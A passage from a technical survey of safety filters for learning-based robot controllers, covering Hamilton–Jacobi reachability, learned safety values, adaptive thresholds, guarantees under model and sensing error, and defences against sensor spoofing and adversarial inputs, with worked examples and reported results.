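Hamilton–Jacobi methods treat everything uncertain, such as wind or weak brakes, as an opponent that picks a disturbance w from a bounded set. The controller tries to maximize the smallest future margin, and the opponent tries to minimize it. Fisac and colleagues point out that a controller that can withstand the best opponent can also withstand any weaker one, including ordinary wind.

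The opponent can also be another vehicle. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses a standard test problem in which one vehicle tries to collide with another.

If the car's brakes may deliver anything from 4.5 to 5 m/s², the opponent picks 4.5 m/s². The stopping distance from 10 m/s becomes 10²/(2 × 4.5), or 11.11 m, and the value at 12 m falls from 2 m to 0.89 m.

In continuous time, f gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state. For a game that ends at time T, the value satisfies the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs* equation:

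min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

Here ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the first is zero, the worst moment is now; if the second is zero, it lies ahead, and V stays constant while both players make their best moves. As T grows, V stops depending on t inside the safe set.

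The stopping margin passes this test. For V = d − v²/10 and exact brakes, ∇V · f is −v(1 + u/5). This is largest at full braking, where it equals zero, so the second term is zero. The first term is v²/10, which is never negative.

The states with V below zero form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the opponent can force a failure. A forward reachable set instead starts from one state and one plan.

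### When the filter takes over

The switching rule is short:

- if V(x) > 0, apply the policy's action;
- otherwise, apply the safe action, which is the u that achieves the maximum in the equation.

This rule assumes that the filter can act the instant V reaches zero. A digital controller acts in discrete time steps, so the filter has to check what the value would be after the proposed action and override the action if that value would be below a small threshold. The car at 12 m with uncertain brakes still has a value of 0.89 m, but it must brake at once because another step at constant speed would make the value negative.

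When the filter intervenes, it could make only the smallest correction that stops V from falling. Fisac and colleagues instead apply the strongest safe action, because it leaves the most margin in case the model is wrong. But the switch can be abrupt, as *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) notes for a robot hand that turns objects between its fingers. The paper therefore also uses V as a control barrier function, which allows smoother corrections. V is suitable because the best action never lets it fall. So for systems small enough to solve, the Hamilton–Jacobi computation supplies the valid barrier function that engineers struggle to write by hand.

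### Why the table grows so quickly

For most systems V has no formula, so the computer stores its value at the points of a grid. With 100 points for each state variable, the grid for a car described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed has 100⁴, or 100 million, values. At four bytes each, they take up 400 megabytes. A drone usually has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Its grid would have 100¹², or 10²⁴, values and take up four trillion terabytes.

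A coarser grid with ten points per variable would shrink the drone's table, but only to about four terabytes, and the points would be more than 2 m apart across a 20 m room. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five variables, compared with Hsu and colleagues' six. Bansal and Tomlin add that very coarse grids have been used for seven variables but quickly accumulate numerical errors.

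Engineers can sometimes split a large system into small parts and solve each part separately, but this works well only if the parts barely affect one another.

Once the table exists, the filter just looks up a value and an action, which takes almost no time. But the table is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, note that recomputing the table whenever the obstacles change is impractical for a robot in operation.

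### Adjusting the disturbance bound in flight

The size of the safe set depends on the disturbance bound, which an engineer may not know in advance. Fisac and colleagues estimate the bound from flight data. Their model has a known part and an unknown error that depends on the state. A Gaussian process estimates the error from the difference between the predicted and measured motion, and its 95 per cent interval at each state becomes the disturbance bound for the game. They then solve the game again to get a new safe set.

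Solving the game takes seconds or longer, and the bound can prove wrong in the meantime. The filter therefore also uses the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the error at the current state lies within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter switches to the safe action even when V is well above zero.

A theorem explains why retreating early can work. Suppose V is 1 at the drone's current state. For V to fall to 0, the drone must cross every contour in between. If the bound is correct everywhere on one of these contours, the safe action can hold the drone there, however wrong the bound is elsewhere.

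Checking a whole contour in flight was too slow, so the experiments checked only the current state, which gives a weaker guarantee. The 95 per cent chance that the bound is right also applies to each state separately, so the chance that it is right everywhere is lower.

In the experiments, a quadrotor learned to follow changes in height between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m above it. Another controller kept it level, which left height and vertical speed as the two state variables. The learner was a simple policy with adjustable weights, not a deep network.

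1. In the first test, all the weights started at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while the filter kept interrupting, which slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 it followed the target height roughly. It never crashed.
2. In the second test, the system computed a new bound after 10 seconds of data. This bound was too narrow and made the safe set too large. The check noticed the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better bound, based on 20 seconds of data, was ready.
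3. In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor that the model did not include. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the quadrotor stayed out of the airflow.

The fan test is the most informative because it compares the same filter with and without the check under a disturbance that violated the filter's assumptions. But it is a demonstration on one vehicle with two state variables, for which computing a new safe set took only about two seconds.

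### Training a network to satisfy the equation

A neural network can replace the table. Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach trains a network to take a state and a time and return V, without being given correct values to copy. At each training step, it picks 65,000 random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training begins at the final time T, where V equals ℓ, and works backwards.

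Most networks use piecewise linear activation functions, which represent slopes poorly. This network uses sine functions instead, because the equation and the safe action both depend on the slope of V. When Bansal and Tomlin tried other activation functions, the mean squared error was about ten times larger.

| Test problem | State variables | Grid points at 100 per variable | DeepReach training time |
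|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative positions | 3 | 10⁶ | 16 hours |
| Two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 10¹² | 17 hours |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 10¹⁸ | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 10²⁰ | 25 hours |

The first two rows describe the same game, which explains why training took about the same time for both. Training time depends more on how complicated the value function V is than on the number of variables. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect this to hold for every system, but they suspect that many robots have fairly simple value functions.

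In the three-vehicle problem, two vehicles try to avoid a pursuer and each other. Engineers usually solve such problems one pair at a time, which misses positions from which the pursuer can force the other two to collide. DeepReach found these positions by solving for all three vehicles together, and simulated pursuits from one of these positions ended in a collision.

### Errors on the unsafe side

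In the three-variable problem, where a grid solution was available for comparison, DeepReach misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume. Even this small error matters because it lies along the edge of the safe set, and a permissive filter lets the policy go right up to that edge. If a network overestimated the car's stopping margin by 30 cm, the filter would brake 30 cm too late, and the car would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that such errors make it hard to give any theoretical guarantee.

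DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can overestimate V as easily as underestimate it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) pushes the errors towards caution in two ways. The network can only subtract from the present margin ℓ, so its estimate of V can never exceed ℓ. It is also trained to solve a version of the equation shifted by a small amount ε, whose exact solution is never above the true value and at most ετ below it, where τ is the time remaining.

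Because of the shift, a network that differs from its target by less than ε at every state never marks an unsafe state as safe. The shift can instead compensate for errors in the model, as long as they change the rate at which V rises or falls by no more than ε.

Of the three methods tested on systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables (the last a quadrotor), this method marked the fewest unsafe states as safe and had the fewest collisions, while intervening only slightly more often.

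The theorem covers the exact solution, but a trained network only approximates it, and no one can test the network in every one of infinitely many states. Givens and colleagues say that a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate of the largest error. For example, if an engineer tests 10,000 random states and finds none wrongly marked safe, the true share of such states is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This limits how common those states are but does not show where they are. A policy that keeps moving towards the edge of the safe set may reach them far more often than random sampling would.

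A grid solution also has numerical errors, but they shrink in a known way as the grid gets finer, and an engineer can add a margin to cover them.

Jang and Xiao use a similar one-sided design for robots whose obstacles change. They cap the margin ℓ beyond a certain distance, so distant obstacles cannot affect V. One network can then take a small map of the robot's surroundings as input, and preparing it for a new scene takes milliseconds.

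### Learning the value from experience

DeepReach needs a model of the system. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn safety values by reinforcement learning, which needs only recorded transitions. The discrete-time equation for V resembles the one that standard algorithms solve, but it has no discount factor, and those algorithms rely on one to converge. The discounted version is

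V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Discounting gives distant dangers less weight, so it makes the value too high. With γ = 0.98, a car at 10 m/s and 9 m from the wall has a discounted value of about +0.3 m, although it needs 10 m to stop. With γ = 0.999, the overestimate shrinks from 1.3 m to about 7 cm. Values of γ close to 1 therefore locate the edge of the safe set more accurately but slow down learning. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which learns safety values for humanoid robots, points out that learning is also slow because each update carries information about a future failure back only one step. It instead combines predictions over many different numbers of steps.

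In a random environment, the same action can lead to a safe future or a crash, so a single worst-case margin is of little use. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces that margin with the probability of ever breaking a rule. If that probability cannot be zero, the paper's training method looks for the policy that does the least total damage and returns to safety where possible.

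### A filter from ordinary Q-learning

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses standard Q-learning with a specially designed reward. Q-learning estimates Q(x, u), the total discounted reward after taking action u in state x. The filter accepts the policy's action if its Q-value is above a threshold and otherwise applies the action with the highest Q-value.

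The reward is between 0 and 1 for each safe step, and is higher further from danger. A fixed penalty for failure can be too small once it is discounted. Suppose γ is 0.99, the penalty is 100 points, and a crash is unavoidable in 100 steps. The agent can collect up to 63 discounted points before the crash, and the discounted penalty is only 37, so this doomed state can have a positive value. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow over time as 1/γᵗ, which cancels the discount. The discounted penalty is then always at least 100 points, more than the agent can collect before crashing, so every doomed state has a negative value and every viable state has a positive value.

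A filter with a threshold of zero provably keeps the system safe if Q is exactly optimal. This guarantee disappears when Q is only approximate, as it is in practice. The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough.

They tested the filter on a simulated Dubins car, a simple model that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a forbidden disc between it and its goal. Without the filter, the policy completed 1.7 per cent of episodes without a violation, and its average score was 46.4. With the filter and a threshold of 67, it completed every episode without one, but its average score fell to 7.1. Some loss was unavoidable because the shortest route crosses the disc. A policy trained with a large penalty for violations also avoided them all, but scored −2.1. The filter also worked with four policies it had not been trained with, including one that acted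 at random, although one of the four had violations in about 1 per cent of episodes.

The other test used a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb is hard to model, and the best simulator the researchers could train had a typical error of about 15°. With a threshold of 90, the filter kept the real limb within the required 30° of vertical during a fixed series of commands that would otherwise have taken it outside that range. Sue and colleagues describe the resulting filter as very conservative. A high threshold can therefore make up for a poor simulator, but someone has to find the right threshold by trial and error.

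### Letting the threshold follow the errors

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which adjusts the threshold while the system runs. The method is designed for robots that sense their surroundings with a camera. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another estimates Q from that list.

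After each step, the filter compares its prediction with a better-informed one that uses the new image. It records how much too optimistic the first prediction was, and ignores errors in the cautious direction. From this record it chooses an allowance q that covers most past errors. It accepts the policy's next action only if

Q(x, a) − q ≥ γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(x)

where ε is a small safety margin.

The share of errors allowed to exceed q also changes. Suppose the target share is 20 per cent and the adjustment rate is 0.05. Each error larger than q lowers the allowed share by four percentage points, which makes q larger. Each step without such an error raises the allowed share by one point. These changes cancel out when errors exceed q in one step out of five.

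This gives a theorem that the share of uncovered errors approaches the target over a long run, wherever the data come from. With these settings and a starting share of 20 per cent, the share is within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps. But the theorem is about errors in the learned value, not collisions. The value can still be too optimistic in a fifth of all steps, and those steps could come just before an obstacle. The backup is also a learned policy without a proof. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the result a soft guarantee.

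In one test, a simulated car had to use only images to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with a negative learned value | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
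| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter did much better than the fixed one without using the safe policy much more often. Each filter reduced the number of goals the car reached by about four-fifths or more. The safety column counts states that are unsafe according to the learned value, so it leaves out any dangers the network missed. A count of actual collisions would have been stronger evidence.

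Another test used a Dubins car with random changes to its speed and steering that were absent from training. With both changes at once, the car spent an average of 17.8 out of about 600 steps below the safety threshold without a filter, 3.4 with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one.

### Avoiding what the model does not know

A learned value is least reliable where there are few data. In *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train several networks to predict the system's motion and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. They then train a filter, entirely inside this learned model, to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The filtered policy collects new data in the real environment, which improves the model, so the next filter can allow more actions.

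The filter outputs a vector that defines a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. The vector points to the allowed side, and its length, between 0 and 1, sets how much the filter forbids. For a single action between −1 and 1, an output of 0.75 allows only actions of 0.5 or more, while 0.25 allows actions of −0.5 or more. Training rewards the filter for staying safe and penalizes longer vectors, so the filter learns to forbid no more than it needs to. Earlier work learned the boundary's coefficients directly, but in the cart-and-pole test that version failed to produce a reliable filter that still allowed good performance.

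The researchers tested the method on a cart balancing a pole, which has 4 state variables, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17. Across ten random seeds, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart, it failed at most once per seed. It performed at least as well as the other safe learning methods, but worse than a similar learner with no safety mechanism.

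The method needs an initial dataset, and the failure counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting it. On the walker, the region where the model was certain grew less, and performance soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues name exploration in large systems as a limitation.

Their definition of a safe state is also weaker than that of the viability kernel. It requires only that some policy can avoid failure with high probability for a limited number of steps, because no controller can rule out failure forever when random disturbances are unbounded. Even this weaker property holds for the real system only to the extent that the learned model is accurate.

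### Legged robots

Learned values allow filters to be built for robots with far too many state variables for a grid. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes one for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The walking policy steers the robot straight toward a 25 cm gap, and the filter changes the policy's actions so that the robot jumps across, lands safely and stays upright.

If a filter only has to avoid failure, the robot rarely makes the jump, because staying on the near side is safe. If the filter must also get the robot to the far side, the robot often makes it across but may fall on landing. The new filter therefore learns a value that covers avoiding failure, reaching the far side and remaining safe there. It succeeded significantly more often than both alternatives in 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, and the real robot also made the jump.

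A legged robot can also end up in a state from which no safe action exists, for example after a hard push. The switching rule then helps little, because it has no safe set to protect. In such a state, the filter in *FAITH* (2026) looks for the action with the least predicted harm. It needs neither a model nor an optimisation at run time.

*Shield-Loco* (2026) cautions that learned reachability filters for legged robots perform well in situations like those in training but remain vulnerable in unfamiliar ones.

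An alternative is to compute the value on a grid for a simplified model of the robot's overall motion, and treat the difference between that model and the real legs as a disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses this approach to plan the motion of a real four-legged robot on an obstacle course. The robot finished without a collision in 58.6 s with a conventional leg controller and in 17.9 s with one trained by reinforcement learning. The safety guarantee holds as long as slipping, sensing errors and the legs' deviations from the plan stay within the assumed disturbance bound, and the grid is fine enough to keep numerical errors smaller than the safety margin.

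## Whether the guarantees hold when the model or the sensing is wrong

Every guarantee described so far holds only if the model, the disturbances, the sensors and the computer all behave as the proof requires. The table restates the main guarantees with their conditions.

| Filter | What the proof establishes | For which states | Model and disturbance | Sensing | If the computation is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
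| Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | No theorem; the corrected action meets the predicted limit one step ahead | Any state with an acceptable action | The learned one-step model is accurate there | Exact signals | Unlikely, as it needs only a few multiplications |
| Control barrier function | The state stays in the safe set | h ≥ 0 | h is valid within the actuators' limits, and the model is exact or a bound covers its error | Exact state | No stored plan |
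| Shielding (Bastani) | No violation | The backup reaches the terminal set within N steps | Known, deterministic dynamics | Exact state and obstacles | The backup approved one step earlier continues |
| Predictive safety filter (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | No violation, with a chosen probability | A valid plan exists | The model error is small enough | Exact state | The previous plan continues |
| RTS (Shao and colleagues) | No collision | At rest, clear of obstacles | The tracking-error set covers every real error | Every obstacle within a fixed distance, all standing still | The previous plan continues to its stop |
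| Polynomial reachable sets (Kochdumper and colleagues) | No collision during the period checked | A safe action exists | Disturbances and model errors stay within their bounds | Measurement errors stay within their bounds | Needs a separate stored manoeuvre |
| Hamilton–Jacobi table | No violation | V ≥ 0 | Disturbances stay within their bound, and grid errors are small | Exact state | Unlikely, as it only looks up a value |
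| Learned safety value | No violation, if the network's error is below a known limit everywhere | States the network marks as safe | As for the table | Exact state, or images like those in training | Unlikely, as it only evaluates a network |

A late computation is often the easiest failure to survive, because several of these filters already hold an approved manoeuvre that ends safely. The conditions on the model and the sensors are harder to meet. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behaviour and a state measured with bounded precision. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, adds that only probabilistic guarantees are possible if disturbances follow an unbounded distribution. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, for example, some rare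 gust will exceed any bound an engineer chooses.

### Error bounds taken from extreme cases

RTS takes its tracking-error bounds from simulations of extreme cases. Shao and colleagues justify this with a single actuator modelled as a *double integrator*, meaning that the command directly sets the acceleration. A feedback law corrects errors in position and speed, and the plan asks for a constant acceleration k. If the actuator starts exactly on its plan, then

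tracking error at time t = k × (a number that depends only on t)

Doubling k doubles the error at every moment, so the largest error occurs at one end of the permitted range of k.

The assumption that what holds for one actuator also holds for a whole car or drone can fail if the system is nonlinear. If a robot's error were k − k³ metres, for k between −1 and 1, the plans at k = −1 and k = 1 would have no error, but a plan with k = 0.58 would stray by about 38 cm. This formula is contrived, but simulating a few thousand plans from the middle of the range would take little compute and could reveal such cases.

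Shao and colleagues also assume that their detailed model describes the robot accurately, and they tested RTS on simulated robots that followed such models. The lack of collisions is therefore some evidence that the sampled bounds are wide enough for the model, but no evidence that they are wide enough for a real car with worn tyres. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same car dynamics represented real car-like robots well, and they note that the method can be extended to a model that is accurate only to within a known error.

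### Corrections learned from data

The safety layer's model has no error bound. In the earlier example, the layer reduced an action to 0.5 so that a signal at 0.85 would rise only to its limit of 0.9. If the true effect in some rarely visited state is 0.14 per unit of action instead of the learned 0.1, the signal rises to 0.92 and exceeds the limit. The formula includes no measure of how few similar states the logs contained.

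Krasowski and colleagues therefore class the layer among probabilistic methods, in which unsafe actions occasionally go undetected. Dalal and colleagues measured zero violations, which is good evidence of safety in small regions that random logging covers well, but much weaker evidence for a cooling plant during a heatwave that its logs do not include.

### Testing a model against recordings

Engineers can check a model by comparing it with recordings of the real machine. A common check is for *reachset conformance*, which *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines through a series of test cases:

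1. Start the robot in a known state, apply a known series of inputs, and record the outputs.
2. Compute the model's reachable set for the same start and inputs.
3. Check that every measurement lies inside the reachable set for that moment.

A safety proof for a model also holds for the machine if the model's reachable sets contain everything the machine could do in every possible test case. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this property as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety from the model to the machine. But no one can record everything a machine could do, so in practice engineers have to use a finite set of measurements instead.

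*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents a way to make a model conform to recorded data. The method keeps the model's equations and adds ranges of uncertainty for the starting state, inputs, disturbances and sensor noise. A linear program then scales these ranges so that the reachable sets are as small as possible but still account for every recording.

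Suppose the car in the wall example brakes at between 4.6 and 5 m/s² in ten recorded stops. A model with exactly that range passes the check, and a filter that uses it allows 10.87 m for a stop from 10 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s² at the eleventh stop, the car needs 11.11 m and may hit the wall.

Lützow and colleagues also bound how often this kind of surprise can happen. If the program adjusts d scaling factors to fit n recordings, the resulting model will, on average, cover at least

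1 − d/(n + 1)

of new test cases. A stronger version gives a confidence level. For a pendulum with five scaling factors, 500 recordings are enough to show that the model covers at least 95 per cent of new cases, with confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Raising the coverage to 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

They also used data from a KUKA industrial robot, cut into windows of about half a second, and applied a stricter check that requires the model to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole. Models fitted to 200 windows reproduced about 98 per cent of new ones. An hour contains 7,200 half-second windows, so at this rate the robot could depart from its model in about 144 of them. Most departures would be harmless because they matter only near an obstacle, but a hard guarantee does not allow any.

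The bound also requires recordings from the conditions in which the robot will work. Lützow and colleagues state that it does not hold if those conditions change, so a thousand recorded stops on dry roads provide no guarantee for stops on ice. If engineers choose unusually demanding test cases, the bound applies to that mix of cases, not to everyday use.

### Obstacles that move by themselves

No filter can prevent every collision with something that moves. For example, a lorry can run into a car waiting at a red light. Krasowski and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often weaken the requirement to *legal safety* or *passive safety*, which leave out unavoidable collisions that others cause. For a car, legal safety means obeying the traffic rules and avoiding any collision that could be its fault. Passive safety means that the robot is stationary if a collision happens.

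A filter still needs some assumption about what other people and vehicles can do. Krasowski points out that a model of the robot is often available or can be estimated from recordings, while the future movements of other road users are much less certain. If the safety requirement is specified too loosely, the filter may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at a junction.

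Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, apply passive safety to a six-joint robot arm working beside a person. The policy chooses a new set of target joint angles every 200 ms or so, and the filter checks the motion every 4 ms. At each check, the filter:

1. plans one more short step towards the target, followed by a full stop along the same path;
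2. computes all the space that the arm could occupy until it stops;
3. computes all the space that the person could reach in the same time;
4. allows the step if the two do not overlap, and otherwise carries out the stop it approved earlier.

The filter represents the arm and the person as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can test these for overlap quickly. Each check takes about 0.5 ms on average.

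The proof assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an international safety standard. It also assumes that the error in measuring the person's position stays within a known bound and that the arm follows its planned path exactly, although Thumm and Althoff cite a way to allow for deviations. The assumed human speed matters because a robot joint turning at its top planned speed of 2 rad/s needs at least 0.2 s to stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, but one moving at 3 m/s covers 60 cm and could touch the arm before it stops.

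In simulation, with randomly chosen targets, an arm trained without the filter had a dangerous collision with the person in about 20 per cent of episodes. With the filter, there were no dangerous collisions. The arm reached its target about 65 per cent of the time in both cases. In about 10 per cent of the filtered episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm, which passive safety permits. The simulated person replayed one recorded movement, with small changes in position and timing, and could not react to the robot. A real person might avoid the stopped arm, but could also move in ways the recording does not include.

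Stopping is a sensible last resort for a robot arm on a workbench, but it is less safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

### Errors in the filter's own measurements

Most of the proofs in the table assume the filter knows the true state, but a real filter has only an estimate. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) notes that a control barrier function requires exact knowledge of the state, which real systems often lack.

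A wider margin solves the problem for the car and the wall. If the speed reading may be wrong by 0.2 m/s, a car that appears to be travelling at 10 m/s could be travelling at 10.2 m/s, and its stopping distance could be 10.40 m instead of 10 m. If the distance reading may also be wrong by 0.5 m, the car needs 0.9 m of extra room. At 20 m/s, the same errors mean it needs 1.3 m.

Steering around an obstacle is harder. If a drone's estimated position could be off to either side, swerving left may be safe from some of its possible positions but not others. A filter that requires one action to be safe for all of them may make the drone pause in front of the obstacle.

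*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise between using the worst possible state and using the estimated state. The filter uses the worst possible state in the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the action, and the estimated state in the part that does, so it can commit to one side of an obstacle. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that outputs an extra margin.

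These filters were tested on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to fly past an obstacle while limiting its tilt and height. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs for each filter at each of two error levels.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error level 0.10 | Unsafe runs, error level 0.30 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
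| Fixed robustness setting, 0.2 | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed robustness setting, 1.0 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| One action safe for all possible states | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the part without the action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.57 ms |

A standard barrier function worked well with small errors but not with large ones. The two fixed settings use the method of Nanayakkara and colleagues, which does not require the designer to know the size of the error. This was also its weakness in this test, because the setting did not adapt when the error grew. The filter that looked for a single action that was safe in every possible state had no unsafe runs, but 2 to 3 per cent of its runs ended before the drone reached the goal.

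After choosing an action, the worst-case version can check whether the barrier condition holds for every possible state. If it does, the action is certainly safe at that moment, but the filter does not guarantee that the check will always succeed. The learned version has no formal guarantee. Both versions require a correct bound on the estimation error.

The researchers also tested the learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. It avoided both obstacles in 7 of 10 runs with a standard barrier function and in all 10 with the learned margin.

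Backup-based filters can make a similar allowance for estimation error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) keeps the estimated state inside a shrunken version of the recoverable set. The true state is then inside the original set as long as the estimation error stays within its bound.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can make a neural network choose a bad action by slightly changing its input. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, warns that they can lead to catastrophic decisions. A safety filter is a strong defence because its proof does not depend on why the policy proposed an action. If an altered camera image makes the policy accelerate towards the wall, a filter that measures the distance with its own radar will still brake in time, though the attacker could keep the car from getting anywhere.

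This defence fails if the attacker can also deceive the filter. Tan, Sundar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) with a real quadrotor that had to stay inside a square 6 m wide. They falsified one of its position readings in four ways, and in three of them the drone left the square even though an ordinary barrier filter was running. In one of these attacks, the reading stayed at 2.5 m, which is inside the boundary, regardless of where the drone was.

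Their own filter uses duplicate sensors and assumes that an attacker controls at most a certain number of them. It leaves out each possible group of attacked sensors in turn and tests whether the remaining readings over a short period fit the drone's model and the known noise limits. Each set of remaining readings that fits gives a plausible state, and the filter looks for an action that is safe for all the plausible states. With this filter, the drone returned to safe flight in all four attacks.

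In the hardware tests, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, and the researchers added the false values in software. Two independent sensors would disagree more than these copies, even without an attack. The proof also assumes that a suitable action always exists, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks leave the system at risk whatever action it takes. In that case, their drone received a command to stop. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach from linear models to general nonlinear ones.

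Cameras are harder to protect because a neural network often turns the image into a position. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that had to stay within 10 m of the centre of a runway. An attack that changed each input value by at most 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft out of bounds. The filter computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for every image within that distance of the one received, then applies a Hamilton–Jacobi check to all positions and headings within those limits. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each step took about 0.03 s of the 0.1 s available.

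The guarantee requires a known limit on the strength of the attack, but a patch of paint on the runway could change some pixels by far more than 0.021. It also requires a single direction of control, such as steering left, to be safe for all possible states near the edge of the safe set. This assumption is reasonable near the side of a runway but not in front of an obstacle. When Rober, Jia and How later ran GUARDIAN in a simpler obstacle test, it often failed to choose a side, and some runs ended in collisions.

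An opponent can also attack physically, for example by blocking or pushing a robot. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a backup policy against a learned opponent that tries to make it fail. Each robot has 62 observations and 12 action components, which makes the game far too large for a Hamilton–Jacobi grid. The training method converges to a local solution of the game, so a real opponent might still find a better attack than the learned opponent did.

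### What collision-free tests can establish

Testing gives evidence that does not depend on a proof, but it takes a very large number of trials to show that failures are rare. Suppose the true probability of a collision is p in each trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

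For the 500 collision-free car tests of RTS, this gives an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent, the lowest that the tests can establish without the proof. Each test was a 500 m drive, so the results alone could not rule out an average of one collision every 84 km. For the walking robot's ten safe runs, the upper bound is 26 per cent. Showing that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a collision.

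The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Half a million simulated drives on dry roads would give a very low bound, but only for dry roads in that simulator.

If the conditions of a safety proof hold, the collision rate is zero, so engineers can concentrate on testing those conditions. A few dozen emergency stops on wet and icy roads could reveal that an assumed braking limit is wrong. Millions of simulated drives would not reveal the error if the simulator used the same limit.

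## What direct comparisons show about collisions, task success and computing time

A filter can prevent collisions by keeping a car parked, so its collision rate means little without some measure of its conservatism. A filter that decides too slowly may be unusable even if it is safe and permissive. Several research groups have run different filters on the same robots to compare their collision rates, conservatism and computing time.

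### Why measures of conservatism disagree

Many tests count the goals a robot reaches, or measure its speed or its distance from a planned path. These results matter most to the robot's users, but they depend on the policy as well as the filter, and the best possible score is often unknown. In one test by Yun and colleagues, a simulated vehicle must follow a wave that swings 2.5 m to either side of a centre line while staying within 1.8 m of that line. A vehicle that followed the wave perfectly within the limit, and ran along the limit wherever the wave went beyond it, would still have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 m. The best filter's error was 0.53 m, so at most about 0.18 m of it was avoidable.

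Wang and colleagues count the gates a simulated car passes on a race track, averaged over the trials without a collision. They also report the share of trials without a collision, because the average could be high for a filter that lets the car drive fast in the easy trials and crash in the hard ones.

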